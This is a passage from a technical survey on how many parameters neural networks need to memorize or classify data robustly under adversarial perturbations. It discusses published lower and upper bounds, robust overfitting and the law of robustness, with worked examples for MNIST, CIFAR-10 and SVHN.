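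The count of 2.4 million weights includes zeros. A network for the same data can give each coordinate its own unit with output max(0, x_j − ρ/2), add up the outputs and compare the sum with (1 − ρ)/2. Every unit outputs zero on the ball around the origin, and unit j outputs at least 1 − ρ on the ball around e_j, so the network is robust for every ρ below 1. It has 3,072 hidden units but only 9,217 non-zero parameters. When Kim and colleagues count only non-zero parameters, their lower bound loses the width term and keeps only the VC term.

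The bound also concerns a data set built for the purpose, in which one point has 3,072 nearest neighbours of the other class in mutually perpendicular directions. It therefore does not show that the images in CIFAR-10 need 768 units. If a data set lies in an r-dimensional subspace, for instance, a network can first project the input onto that subspace. The projection leaves the separation unchanged and does not enlarge the balls, so the problem becomes r-dimensional and the bound falls to at most ρ²r.

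A similar bound holds when distance is measured as the largest change in any one coordinate, as it was for the image collections' ρ values given earlier. Yu and colleagues had shown that, when n exceeds d, some data set requires a width of d for some ρ below 1. Kim and colleagues prove that the first layer needs min(n − 1, d) units for every ρ above ½, and ρ² times that number for smaller ρ. The worst data set with SVHN's dimension and ratio (ρ = 0.66) therefore needs 3,072 units, and the worst with CIFAR-10's (ρ = 0.29) needs about 260.

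### Small perturbations cost little

A network needs fewer units in its first layer if ρ is small, because it can project the data to fewer dimensions and classify the projections. A projection onto m random directions shrinks the distances between data points by a factor of about √(m/d), but a ball keeps its radius. Kim and colleagues show that, for some projection, balls of different classes stay apart as long as ρ is at most (2/5)·√(m/d). Therefore m must be of order ρ²d, and at least of order log n so that no two points end up too close.

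Egosi and colleagues developed the same idea independently. Their formulas imply that for 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, a width of 50 is enough for ρ up to about 0.011. They also prove that networks of a fixed width k cannot be robust on every data set if ρ exceeds 4,832·n^(−2/k). For width 12, which is enough for ordinary memorization with about √n parameters, the constant is so large that the theorem excludes nothing until n exceeds 10²². The first-layer bound of Kim and colleagues already excludes width 12 at ρ = 0.5 when both d and n − 1 exceed 48.

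For ρ above 1/(5√d), Kim and colleagues project the input to order ρ²d dimensions and then compare it with the training points one after another. The network has width of order ρ²d and depth of order n, so it has order nρ⁴d² parameters.

For smaller ρ, order log n dimensions are enough, and the network no longer has to treat the training points individually. It divides the projected space into a grid of cells, gives each cell an integer index and memorizes the label for each index with the √n method. Each cell's side is about 1/√d times half the separation, small enough that no cell contains points of two classes. This works if every projected ball lies inside a single cell. Along each coordinate, the fraction of grid positions that cut a given ball is the ball's diameter divided by the cell's side. If this fraction is below 1/n, some grid position cuts none of the n balls. This holds when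 ρ is at most about 1/(n√d), and Kim and colleagues prove the result for ρ up to 1/(5n√d). Robustness then requires no extra parameters, apart from logarithmic factors.

This range of ρ is extremely small. For 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, it ends at 7 × 10⁻⁸, which limits perturbations to about one 14-millionth of half the separation.

When ρ is between 1/(5n√d) and 1/(5√d), a single grid position cannot miss all the balls, but it can miss a group of about 1/(ρ√d) of them. The network therefore handles the points in about nρ√d groups, each with its own grid position. The number of parameters needed to memorize a group is about the square root of the group's size, so the total over all groups is of order n·d^(1/4)·√ρ.

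In this range the network makes errors. A ReLU network is continuous, so its output cannot jump from one index to the next at a cell wall and is unreliable in a thin band around the wall. Kim and colleagues can make these bands cover an arbitrarily small share of each ball, but an attacker needs only one point in a band. The result therefore protects against random perturbations more than adversarial ones. Using units that jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold removes the errors without changing the parameter count. For an exact fit with ReLU units alone, the best published bound in this range is of order n + d, from the construction of Egosi and colleagues.

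### The remaining gap

The table lists the published bounds for Euclidean distance and n ≥ d. Parameter counts include all matrix entries, and the bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors. The last column gives the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound for n = 50,000 and d = 3,072.

| Range of ρ | P is at least | P need be at most | Ratio in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1/(5n√d) | √n + d | √n + d (Kim and colleagues) | 1 |
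| 1/(5n√d) to 1/(5√d) | √n + d | n + d (Egosi and colleagues), or n·d^(1/4)·√ρ + d with a small share of errors (Kim and colleagues) | 16 for an exact fit |
| 1/(5√d) to √(1 − 1/d) | ρ²d² + √(n/(1 − ρ²)) + d | nρ⁴d² + d (Kim and colleagues) | 12,500 at ρ = 0.5 |
| √(1 − 1/d) to 1 | d² + √(nd) | nd² (Yu and colleagues) | 50,000 |

The nearest-neighbour network narrows the gap in the last two rows. Its 1.8 billion parameters are about 770 times the lower bound at ρ = 0.5 and about 190 times the lower bound for ρ close to 1.

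The conference abstract of Kim and colleagues states that the upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors for every ρ if d is comparable to n or larger. The version with full proofs does not include this claim and still lists a gap for all but the smallest ρ. For d ≥ n, the nearest-neighbour network has order nd parameters and the first-layer lower bound is of order ρ²nd, so the two match at any fixed ρ.

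When n is much larger than d, part of the gap comes from depth. For ρ above √(1 − 1/d), the VC dimension must be at least of order nd, so by the result of Bartlett and others, a network with L layers needs at least order nd/L parameters, up to logarithms. The nearest-neighbour network has about log₂ n layers and order nd non-zero parameters, so no network of similar depth can be much smaller. A much deeper network might be much smaller, since the lower bound for unlimited depth is only of order √(nd) non-zero parameters.

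At moderate values such as ρ = 0.5, the gap also widens as the training set grows. If d stays fixed, the lower bound on the number of parameters grows as √n, while the number used by the known exact constructions grows in proportion to n. Yang and Yang sharpened the bounds for ordinary memorization in 2026, but their results do not settle which of the two rates is right for robust memorization.

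## Parameters needed to be robust on unseen data

A network that robustly memorizes its training points can still have a large robust test error, which measures robustness on unseen data. Li and colleagues prove that, for some pairs of classes, this error stays above a constant unless the number of parameters P is exponential in d, even though a hyperplane separates the two classes.

### A smooth classifier that may be hard to represent

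For two classes A and B with separation s, the nearest-class rule can be written as the sign of a smooth score. Yang and colleagues use the score

(dist(x, B) − dist(x, A)) / s,

where dist(x, A) is the distance from x to the nearest point of A. A step of length t changes each distance by at most t, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 2/s. The score is at least 1 on A and at most −1 on B, which puts the decision boundary at least s/2 away from both. Li and colleagues use a ratio with the same sign and the same limit on the Lipschitz constant:

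f*(x) = (dist(x, B) − dist(x, A)) / (dist(x, B) + dist(x, A)).

This score is exactly 1 on A and −1 on B. Within distance ε of A, it is at least 1 − ρ, where ρ is the robustness ratio. For example, if the separation is 2 and x lies on a shortest line between the classes, 0.5 from A and 1.5 from B, the score is 0.5. A network that differs from f* by less than 1 − ρ everywhere therefore has the right sign within distance ε of either class.

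Li and colleagues' Theorem 3.3 provides such a network for any two separated classes in the unit cube. The construction divides the cube into cells so small that f* hardly changes within each one. Each cell has side length of order (1 − ρ)s, so the network has about (C/((1 − ρ)s))^d parameters for some constant C. Its robust test error is zero for every distribution on the two classes.

By Theorem 3.4, the number of parameters P must be exponential in d in the worst case, even without robustness. A grid with spacing s has at least (1/s)^d points in the unit cube. However we label these points, the classes are at least s apart if distance is the largest change in any one coordinate. A network architecture that can classify every pair of classes with this separation can therefore label the grid in every possible way, so its VC dimension is at least (1/s)^d. Since the VC dimension is at most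 of order P², P must be at least of order s^(−d/2), up to a factor polynomial in d. The data needed for learning can also grow exponentially in d if we assume only smoothness. According to *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), the test error for functions with no structure beyond Lipschitz continuity falls only as n^(−1/d) with n training examples, so halving it takes 2^d times as much data.

Theorem 3.4 cannot explain why accurate networks are vulnerable, since it implies that networks of moderate size should not be accurate either. Image classes evidently have more structure than just being separated. To isolate how many parameters robustness itself requires, Li and colleagues studied classes that are easy to classify accurately.

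### Points close to a hyperplane

Their main result, Theorem 4.3, holds both for Euclidean distance and for the largest change in any one coordinate. For a small fixed separation s and every dimension d, there is a size P_d, at least of order s^(−(d−1)/6), such that for every ρ between 0 and 1, the unit cube contains two classes with the following properties.

- Their separation is at least s, and a hyperplane separates them.
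- Every ReLU network with at most P_d parameters has a robust test error of at least Cμ at radius ρs/2, for every μ-balanced distribution on the two classes.

A distribution is μ-balanced if every set of data points has at least μ times its probability under the uniform distribution. The constant C does not depend on any other quantity, and the proof gives C = 0.1. The two classes may depend on d and ρ, but the result holds with the same two classes for every network of the given size.

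Without the robustness requirement, the task is easy. By Theorem 4.4, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a hyperplane with test error at most β using on the order of d/β² training points.

Two classes can be far apart and have a flat boundary between them, yet still need a complicated robust boundary. A three-dimensional example is a horizontal sheet of squared paper at height ½, with one data point slightly above or slightly below each crossing of the lines. The points above form one class and the points below form the other, so the sheet classifies all of them correctly. But every point is less than ε from the sheet, so a perturbation can push it through. A robust boundary has to pass under the whole ball around each upper point and over the whole ball around each lower point, so it needs a dent or a bump at every crossing.

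The separation is still large. No crossing has both an upper and a lower point, so the nearest point of the other class is at least one square away, and the squares can be much larger than the gap between the two layers.

In d dimensions, each of the first d − 1 coordinates takes one of K = ⌊1/s⌋ evenly spaced values, and the last coordinate is the height. With SVHN's dimension and separation (d = 3,072 and s = 0.094), K is 10 and the sheet has 10³⁰⁷¹ crossings. The theorem's lower bound is then about 10⁵¹² parameters, up to a constant factor.

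### The counting proof

Let M be the number of crossings. Each crossing is within ε of its data point, so a network that is robust at the data point gives the crossing the same label. All crossings have height ½, so height no longer determines the label there. If networks of a given size could be perfectly robust for every arrangement of upper and lower points, they could label the M crossings in every possible way, and their VC dimension would be at least M.

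The theorem also has to exclude networks that make a few errors. Such networks need not produce every labelling, so the definition of the VC dimension does not apply directly. We therefore count the label patterns that the networks must produce on the crossings. With ten crossings and one allowed error, each pattern is good enough for 11 labellings, the one it matches exactly and the ten that differ from it in one place. There are 1,024 labellings, so the networks must produce at least 1,024/11 patterns, which rounds up to 94.

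By a standard lemma, a class of classifiers with VC dimension v can produce at most

C(M, 0) + C(M, 1) + … + C(M, v)

patterns on M points. For ten points this is 56 if v = 2 and 176 if v = 3, so the VC dimension must be at least 3. For large M and 10% errors, the same calculation requires about 2^(0.53M) patterns and a VC dimension of about 0.12M. The permitted errors therefore cost only a constant factor. If the networks are too small for this VC dimension, some labelling leaves every one of them wrong at more than a tenth of the crossings, and so not robust at the data points there.

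Li and colleagues use this simple count in a later theorem about manifolds. The count works for any error rate below 50%, so on a suitable labelling with uniformly distributed data, networks of less than exponential size do hardly better than guessing at the crossings. For Theorem 4.3, they instead count labelled subsets of half the crossings, which gives a VC dimension of at least M/20 but works only for error rates below 25%.

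The 6 in the exponent of Theorem 4.3 comes from a loose step in the proof. The VC dimension bound applies to networks of one layout, so Li and colleagues embed all networks with P parameters in a single network with up to P³ parameters, whose VC dimension can be of order P⁶. Counting the patterns for each layout separately and adding the counts gives a tighter bound. There are at most P^(cP) layouts for some constant c, which is negligible compared with 2^(0.53M). P² must then be at least of order M, so P is at least of order K^((d−1)/2). For the SVHN figures, this raises the requirement from 10⁵¹² to about 10¹⁵³⁵ parameters.

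No larger exponent is possible for these classes, because a network can round the first d − 1 coordinates to the grid, combine them into a single number for the crossing, and look up the label using the method that memorizes M points with about √M parameters. Neither this construction nor the improved exponent comes from a published source.

Theorem 4.5 extends the result to any family of classifiers whose VC dimension is at most polynomial in the number of parameters, such as networks with sigmoid or piecewise polynomial units. The facet bound for nested spheres, by contrast, holds only for piecewise-flat boundaries.

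### How much depends on the labels

The bound is exponential because the labels at the crossings have no pattern, not because the boundary has many bumps. If the upper and lower points alternated like the colours of a chessboard, the label would change between every two neighbouring crossings, but it would depend only on whether the sum of the grid positions is even or odd.

With the SVHN figures, a network can round each of the 3,071 coordinates with a nine-step staircase function, using two hidden units per step. Fifteen folds of two units each then determine whether the sum of the rounded values is even. The network has 55,308 hidden units and about 220,000 non-zero parameters, and is robust at the usual ε of 0.031 on all 10³⁰⁷¹ points. This example, too, was worked out for the comparison. As with nested spheres, the boundary has exponentially many pieces but a short description.

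Most labellings, like most functions, have no short description, so a labelling chosen at random almost certainly needs many parameters. We can infer little from this about the labels of photographs. Li and colleagues conjecture that trained networks have poor robust test accuracy because of limited expressive power, not because of the training algorithms. This would follow from their proof only if the correct labels of slightly perturbed images were almost as patternless as coin flips. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* instead describes structure in real data, such as the local organization of images. It also cites a result that deep networks can represent functions composed of simpler local ones with exponentially fewer parameters than shallow networks.

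Even a network of unlimited size would fail on the hard classes without enough training data. A training set of n points reveals the labels of at most n crossings. If the labelling is random, the training data contain no information about the other labels, so any classifier trained on them is wrong at about half of the remaining crossings. Learning the task robustly therefore takes exponentially many training points as well as exponentially many parameters. The example doesn't show whether a lack of capacity or a lack of data is to blame, and *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* favours a lack of data. It concludes that robust classifiers that generalize are hard to learn, and that the amount of training data matters greatly.

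Theorem 4.3 covers arbitrarily small perturbations, but only because the data are chosen after ρ, with points closer to the sheet when ρ is smaller. Once the classes are fixed, the flat sheet is robust at every radius smaller than the points' distance from it. A similar explanation would work for images only if most images lay within ε of every simple accurate boundary. Trained networks do have boundaries that close to most images, but this does not show that all simple accurate boundaries do.

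### Features that a perturbation can erase

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) had already given examples in which robustness needs a more complex classifier than accuracy does. Distance in these examples is the largest change in any one coordinate. Nakkiran distinguishes this explanation of why robust classifiers are hard to learn from two others, that they need more training data and that they take more computation to find.

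One example shows a modest gap. The class y is +1 or −1, and each coordinate independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y otherwise. With d = 100,000, the sign of the sum of the coordinates gives the wrong class in only about one in ten billion cases. But the sum is typically about 2,000 in absolute value, and a perturbation of ½ in every coordinate can shift it by 50,000, which is enough to flip its sign. No choice of weights avoids this, since every linear classifier has a robust test error of at least about 11% at ε = ½.

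Nakkiran proves that linear classifiers that add up some of the coordinates become more accurate but less robust as they use more coordinates, and that one with a very small ordinary error has a robust error close to 100%. A non-linear classifier avoids this trade-off by rounding each coordinate to −1 or +1 before adding, which undoes the perturbation. Two ReLU units per coordinate are enough for this rounding, so a robust classifier on d coordinates needs at most 2d hidden units.

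In the other example, the gap is exponential. The input consists of m random bits z and one extra coordinate equal to ε·g(z), where g is a fixed function that maps each m-bit string to 0 or 1. The label is g(z). A classifier that reads only the extra coordinate is always right, but a perturbation of size ε can erase that coordinate, so a robust classifier must compute g from z. If g is a random function, any program that runs for less than 2^(cm) steps, for some constant c, does barely better than guessing.

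Ordinary training encourages a network to rely on the extra coordinate. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) proves that if perturbing the training data makes them harder to fit, a network that minimizes the ordinary training error may have low robust accuracy on unseen data. This can happen because the network fits simple features first and ignores complex robust ones.

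Li and colleagues' hard classes have the same design as Nakkiran's exponential example, with the bits z corresponding to the position on the sheet and the extra coordinate to the height. The classes in Nakkiran's example have separation 1, because inputs with different z differ by 1 in at least one coordinate, and a hyperplane separates them, although Li and colleagues list Nakkiran's paper among works that do not take the separation of real data into account. Theorem 4.3 adds an explicit parameter count, an arbitrarily small separation and a version for Euclidean distance.

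Nakkiran remarks that a function as hard as g is unlikely to appear in nature, and suggests that a function hard only for networks of a particular bounded size is more realistic. Such a function would be enough to explain adversarial examples by limited capacity. If classifying images robustly took a thousand times as many parameters as current networks have, those networks would fail even without an exponential lower bound.

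### Data on a low-dimensional manifold

Images may fill only a small part of the input space. Li and colleagues cite a study that reduced the 784 pixel values of each MNIST digit to about 10 numbers, and *The Physics of Data and Tasks* reports that the intrinsic dimension of visual data is routinely in the tens or hundreds. The relevant model is a k-dimensional manifold, a possibly curved surface that looks like ordinary k-dimensional space up close.

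If both classes lie on such a manifold, Theorem 5.5 gives a robust network with at most about

(2√d/((1 − ρ)s))^k′

parameters, where k′ is of order k log d. The proof covers the manifold with small patches and projects each patch onto k′ random directions, which nearly preserves the relative distances within it. The network approximates f* on every projected patch and blends the results with weights that add up to 1. This requires an assumption that the weights can be simple piecewise polynomials.

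The paper describes the bound as exponential in k, but k′ includes a logarithm of d and the base of the power includes √d, so for fixed s and ρ the exponent is of order k(log d)². At d = 784, the two logarithms multiply k by about 22, before any constants. Theorem 5.5 also considers only perturbations that stay on the manifold. An adversarial perturbation of an image can go in any direction, and the network in the theorem need not withstand one that leaves the manifold.

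The corresponding lower bound, Theorem 5.8, uses the largest change in any one coordinate as the distance and applies to manifolds with non-negative Ricci curvature, such as flat ones and spheres. On each of them, some pair of classes with separation at least s forces a constant robust test error on every network with fewer than order

(s√(d/k))^(−k/2)

parameters. As printed, the theorem cannot hold for every manifold of this kind, since a sphere with a diameter below s has no room for two classes with separation s. The proof drops the manifold's volume from the formula, so the result needs the volume not to be too small.

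The formula is also below 1 unless k exceeds s²d. Given each dataset's dimension and separation, this threshold is 426 for MNIST, 138 for CIFAR-10 and 27 for SVHN. If MNIST digits have an intrinsic dimension of about 10, the theorem gives no useful lower bound on the size of networks that classify them. For SVHN with k = 100, the lower bound would be about 10¹⁴ parameters, ignoring constants and the volume.

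A more basic limitation is that the proof of Theorem 5.8 never uses the perturbations. It packs well-separated points onto the manifold, gives them arbitrary labels and counts the label patterns at the points themselves. The bound therefore applies to ordinary test error too, as Theorem 3.4 does, and does not show that robustness requires more parameters on a manifold. Such a bound does follow from Theorem 4.3. If the sheet and its data points lie in a k-dimensional face of the unit cube, a hyperplane still separates the classes, but a robust network needs at least order s^(−(k−1)/6) parameters. The perturbations in that proof stay within the face, so this lower bound uses the same notion of robustness as Theorem 5.5.

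### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training often produces a network that is accurate on unseen images and robust on its training images, but not robust on unseen ones. On CIFAR-10 with the usual ε, accuracy on unseen images is above 80% without perturbations and close to 50% with them. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023) offers two explanations, one based on capacity and the other on the training process.

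The capacity explanation starts from a network of size polynomial in d that is accurate but not robust. It takes only about nd more parameters to make this network robust on the training set, by replacing its output with the stored label inside the ball around each of the n training points. The combined network is still accurate but not robust on unseen data. Full robustness can require exponential size, so a network of moderate size may be large enough for the combined solution but not for one that is robust on unseen data.

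Li and Li also state an exponential lower bound, Theorem 4.7, for classes that some network of polynomial size classifies accurately. This bound already follows from the hard classes of Theorem 4.3, which a hyperplane separates, because a hyperplane is itself a small accurate classifier. Li and Li present Theorem 4.7 as a generalization of the bound for classes that a hyperplane separates, but their new result on capacity is the upper bound for the combined network.

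Their measurements fit the idea that trained networks store balls around the training points. After adversarial training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the loss around the training points was nearly flat within the radius used in training and steep beyond it. Around unseen CIFAR-10 images, the loss became steeper within that radius as training went on.

Li and Li also adversarially trained networks of different sizes. On CIFAR-10, they widened a standard 34-layer network by factors of 1, 2, 5 and 10, and its robust training accuracy was 64%, 80%, 97% and 99.6%, respectively. The gap between robust training and test accuracy stayed large at first and shrank gradually in the largest networks. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, the smallest networks learned to give the same answer for every image, although ordinary training made them accurate. A network 12 times the base size reached a robust training accuracy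 of 99.3%. Fitting these training sets robustly took more capacity than fitting them accurately, but networks about ten times larger were enough. The experiments do not test whether robustness on unseen images needs exponential size.

The explanation based on the training process uses a simplified model of images. Each input consists of several patches. One contains a signal, which is a fixed vector multiplied by the class (+1 or −1), and the others contain random noise perpendicular to that vector. The attack acts only on the signal and can remove almost all of it, but cannot reverse it. Li and Li prove that, in this model, adversarial training of a two-layer convolutional network goes through three phases.

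1. The network learns the signal until it classifies unperturbed inputs correctly.
2. This learning nearly stops, because the perturbed training inputs contain too little of the signal to strengthen it further.
3. The network memorizes the noise in each training input, which lets it classify the perturbed training inputs correctly.

Memorizing the noise in the training inputs does not help on unseen inputs, because their noise is different. The final network has a small ordinary test error and a small robust training error, but its robust test error is nearly ½ or higher.

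Lack of capacity does not cause the failure in this model. If all the network's filters pointed along the signal vector, the noise would have no effect on the score, and the attack could shrink the score but not change its sign. The same network could therefore be perfectly robust with different weights, but training does not find them. The accompanying simulation is less informative. Its network reached 98.5% ordinary test accuracy, 100% robust training accuracy and 17.5% robust test accuracy, but the perturbation radius equaled the signal's strength, so the attack could erase the signal and no classifier could have exceeded 50% robust accuracy on unseen data.

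Li and Li also prove an upper bound on the gap between robust training and test loss, proportional to the average steepness of the loss near unseen data multiplied by n^(−1/(d+2)). For CIFAR-10 this factor is 0.996, so the training set barely reduces the bound, and only a smoother loss can reduce it substantially. *Does Order Matter* (2026) connects the law of robustness, which also concerns smoothness, to robustness on unseen data.

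## Parameters needed for a smooth fit to noisy data

If a training set contains wrong labels, a network that fits it perfectly has to change its output around each mislabelled point. A function with about n parameters can generally fit n training points if it is allowed to be steep. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a function with a small Lipschitz constant needs about nd parameters, where d is the dimension of the data. The proof of this "law of robustness" uses the fact that smooth functions are almost constant on many kinds of high-dimensional data.

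### Isoperimetry as concentration

The isoperimetric inequality in the area proof for nested spheres compares bodies of equal volume. A version also holds on the surface of a sphere, where a round cap has the smallest boundary of all regions with the same area. A region expands through its boundary, so a cap also gains the least area when regions of equal area expand by the same distance. Any region that covers half the sphere therefore covers at least as much after expanding as a half-sphere expanded by the same distance.

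In high dimensions, expanding a half-sphere slightly makes it cover nearly the whole sphere. On a sphere of radius 1, expanding it by 0.1 raises the share of the sphere it covers from 50% to 55% in three dimensions and to 98.7% in 500. In 3,072 dimensions, the dimension of CIFAR-10 images, about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ of the sphere remains uncovered.

Let f be a function on this sphere with Lipschitz constant 1 and median m. On at least half of the sphere, f is at most m, so within distance 0.1 of that half, f is at most m + 0.1. In 3,072 dimensions, f therefore exceeds m + 0.1 on at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ of the sphere. By the same argument, f is below m − 0.1 on at most the same fraction.

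Isoperimetry of a distribution is this property of functions. A distribution has it with constant c if every bounded function with Lipschitz constant L satisfies

P(|f(x) − mean of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²))

for every t ≥ 0. As von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Price of Robustness*, this is equivalent to the statement that expanded regions cover almost everything. Bubeck and Sellke list Gaussian vectors of typical length 1 and uniform distributions on suitably scaled spheres and cubes as examples. The property also holds on manifolds with sufficiently positive Ricci curvature, and there the manifold's own dimension takes the place of d.

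### The law of robustness

Suppose the labels are numbers between −1 and 1. The noise level σ² is the variance of the label given the input, averaged over inputs. For example, if the true classes are −1 and 1 and a random 5% of the labels are flipped, σ² is 4 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.19. No function has an expected squared error below σ² on fresh data, but a function can have a lower error on the training set by fitting some of the noise.

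Bubeck and Sellke prove that, with high probability over the training set, every function in the class with a mean squared training error of at most σ² − γ has a Lipschitz constant of at least order

(γ/σ) · √(nd/P),

up to logarithmic factors. If γ and σ are fixed, a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with n or d requires about nd parameters. With only about n parameters, the constant is at least of order √d.

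A sum of bumps shows that no more parameters are necessary. Random points on a sphere of radius 1 are almost certainly at least 1 apart in high dimension, unless n is enormous, so bumps of radius ½ centered on the training points do not overlap. If the height of each bump is the label of its point, the sum fits every label with a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. It has n(d + 1) parameters, the positions and labels of the training points. To save parameters, the function can first project the inputs onto P/n fixed directions, as long as P/n is at least of order log n. The projected points are closer together, so the bumps must be steeper, and the Lipschitz constant grows as √(nd/P), doubling when the number of parameters is cut to a quarter.

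The lower bound for robust memorization is only of order √(nd), even when ρ is close to 1. That bound allows weights of any size, whereas the law of robustness assumes bounded weights, which limits how much information each parameter can store.

### The proof for a finite class

In the simplest case, the labels are fair coin flips between −1 and 1, and the class consists of M functions with Lipschitz constant at most L. Take one of these functions and suppose that its mean is at most 0. To fit a point with label 1 exactly, the function must exceed its mean by at least 1. By isoperimetry, this happens with probability at most 2e^(−d/(2cL²)). About n/2 of the points have the label 1, and the points are independent, so the function fits all of them with probability at most

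(2e^(−d/(2cL²)))^(n/2).

If the mean is positive, the points with label −1 give the same bound.

With d = 784, c = 1 and L = 5, the probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ for one point and 10⁻³²⁵⁴ for 500 points, half of a training set of 1,000. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of the M functions fits is at most M times the chance for a single function. A class of 10³²⁰⁰ functions therefore almost certainly contains no function that fits. In general, ln M must be at least about nd/(4cL²), so L must be at least about ½√(nd/(c ln M)).

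This simple case applies to networks on a computer. If each of the P parameters is a 32-bit number, a network of a given layout can compute at most 2^(32P) functions, so ln M is at most 22.2P. For L = 2, which the bumps achieve, the argument then gives a lower bound of about 2.2 parameters per training point at d = 784 and 8.6 at d = 3,072. The bumps use d + 1 parameters per point, about 360 times as many in both cases. This calculation is not in Bubeck and Sellke's paper. It shows that "about nd" describes how the number of parameters grows with n and d, but the constant in front could be far below 1.

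The full proof also covers approximate fits and labels that are partly predictable. It writes each label as a predictable part g(x) plus noise z. The training error of a function f is then

mean of z² + 2 · mean of z(g − f) + mean of (g − f)².

The mean of z² is close to σ², the mean of zg is close to zero, and the last term is never negative. The training error can therefore fall to σ² − γ only if the mean of zf is at least about γ/2. The proof uses γ/4 to allow for random fluctuations.

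A smooth function is unlikely to reach that value. By isoperimetry, f(x) is the mean of f plus a deviation of order L/√d. The mean contributes almost nothing, because the noise averages out over the training set. The deviations are multiplied by independent noise, so the average of these products over n points is of order L/√(nd). The probability that this average reaches γ/8 is at most 2 exp(−γ²nd/(10⁴cL²)), and a union bound extends the result to all M functions.

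### From finite classes to networks

A network with real-valued parameters belongs to an infinite class, so the union bound does not apply directly. Bubeck and Sellke choose a finite net of parameter settings such that the output of every network in the class stays within γ/8 of the output of some network in the net. If the parameter space has diameter W, and a change of size s in the parameters changes the output by at most Js, then about (1 + 60WJ/γ)^P settings are enough. The net has the role of the finite class, with

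ln M ≤ P · ln(1 + 60WJ/γ).

For weights of moderate size and a fixed number of layers, the logarithm is small, and the law follows.

With D layers, J can grow exponentially in D, which weakens the lower bound to order √(nd/(DP)). Taken alone, this bound favours deep networks over wide ones, but the factor D almost disappears if the product of the individual layers' Lipschitz constants is at most polynomial in n and d. Bubeck and Sellke know of no network that needs a large product to achieve a small overall Lipschitz constant.

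A weight that several units share, as in convolutional networks, counts as one parameter. If only s parameters are non-zero, s replaces P, and the total number enters only through a logarithm. Bubeck and Sellke conclude that distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, cannot avoid the law unless the large network is exponentially large.

### What fails without each premise

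Without label noise, the class could consist of a single smooth function that is right everywhere, so no lower bound on the number of parameters would be possible. The law also applies only to functions that fit the noise, so it doesn't cover a network whose training stops when its error reaches the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) in support of such early stopping. Some noise is realistic. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the labels in widely used data sets are wrong.

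Without isoperimetry, a smooth function can vary widely over the data, and it matches random labels more easily. Data with well-separated classes are an example, because a smooth function can be 1 on all cats and −1 on all dogs. Bubeck and Sellke therefore allow a mixture of k distributions, each of which satisfies isoperimetry on its own. Their theorem then requires

10⁴ · k · ln(8k/δ) ≤ nγ²,

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. For ten components and δ = 0.1, this takes at least 668,000 training points, even with γ = 1, and MNIST has only 60,000. The constants are probably far from the best possible, but as stated the theorem does not cover MNIST with one component per digit. Bubeck and Sellke also consider distributions that satisfy only a Poincaré inequality, a weaker form of concentration, and the lower bound on L then falls to order n√d/P.

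Without a limit on the size of the parameters, even one parameter can be enough for a smooth fit. Bubeck and Sellke build a three-layer network with a single adjustable parameter and a Lipschitz constant of order d^1.5. The signs of the coordinates divide the sphere into 2^d pieces, and each of the 2^(2^d) ways to label these pieces corresponds to one integer value of the parameter. Narrow gaps between the pieces keep the function smooth. For up to 2^d/100 random points with random labels, some value of the parameter almost certainly fits at least three quarters of them. The law, if it applied here, would require a Lipschitz constant that grows exponentially with d. The network's activation function is complicated and has no explicit formula, and Bubeck and Sellke leave open whether ReLU networks can do the same.

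The law also depends on measuring smoothness by the function's steepest slope. A function that is flat almost everywhere, with a narrow spike at each training point, can fit noisy labels while the average square of its slope is exponentially small. A large Lipschitz constant therefore does not imply that most inputs have adversarial examples nearby. The law need not hold for other measures of smoothness. Bubeck and Sellke cite a proof that the Barron norm, which measures the smoothness of two-layer networks, has no trade-off with network size.

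### MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The value of nd for real images depends heavily on the choice of d. The table compares the number of pixel values with the lower effective dimensions that Bubeck and Sellke consider for MNIST and ImageNet.

| Data set | n | Pixel values per image | nd | nd with effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 784 | 47 million | 10⁶ to 10⁷ |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,072 | 154 million | no estimate |
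| ImageNet | 1.4 × 10⁷ | about 2 × 10⁵ | 2.8 × 10¹² | 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ |

Bubeck and Sellke compare the MNIST figure with adversarial training experiments by Madry and others (2018). Robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at roughly 3 million. An effective dimension between 15 and 150 gives 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters, which is closer to the parameter counts in the experiments than the classical rule of one parameter per training point.

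The comparison requires several assumptions, and Bubeck and Sellke call it highly speculative. MNIST has no known noise level, so they use the error rate of good ordinary models, a few per cent, in its place. The experiments measured robust accuracy on unseen data, whereas the law concerns training error and the Lipschitz constant. The experiments also limited the largest change to any one pixel, while the law uses Euclidean distance. Because the range of effective dimensions spans a factor of ten, matching the experiments is fairly easy.

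Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a smooth fit to ImageNet needs 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. They suggest that robust ImageNet models might not have existed yet simply because networks were too small. Their estimate implies an effective dimension between about 700 and 7,000, but they also cite a measurement that puts ImageNet's intrinsic dimension at about 40. That value gives nd = 5.6 × 10⁸, which is within the range of the existing networks. They note that a manifold of small radius behaves as if it had a higher dimension, which could justify a larger value. Their comparison doesn't include a measurement of this effect for ImageNet, so the suggested shortage of parameters rests on a rough guess about the dimension.

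### Other distributions, losses and models

Wu and colleagues drop the isoperimetry assumption. They prove that, for any distribution in the unit ball and any way of measuring distance, a fit below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least order γ√(n/P). The proof replaces isoperimetry with the fact that a function with Lipschitz constant L can vary by at most L times the diameter of the data. This gives a concentration bound without the factor d in the exponent, which removes √d from the law.

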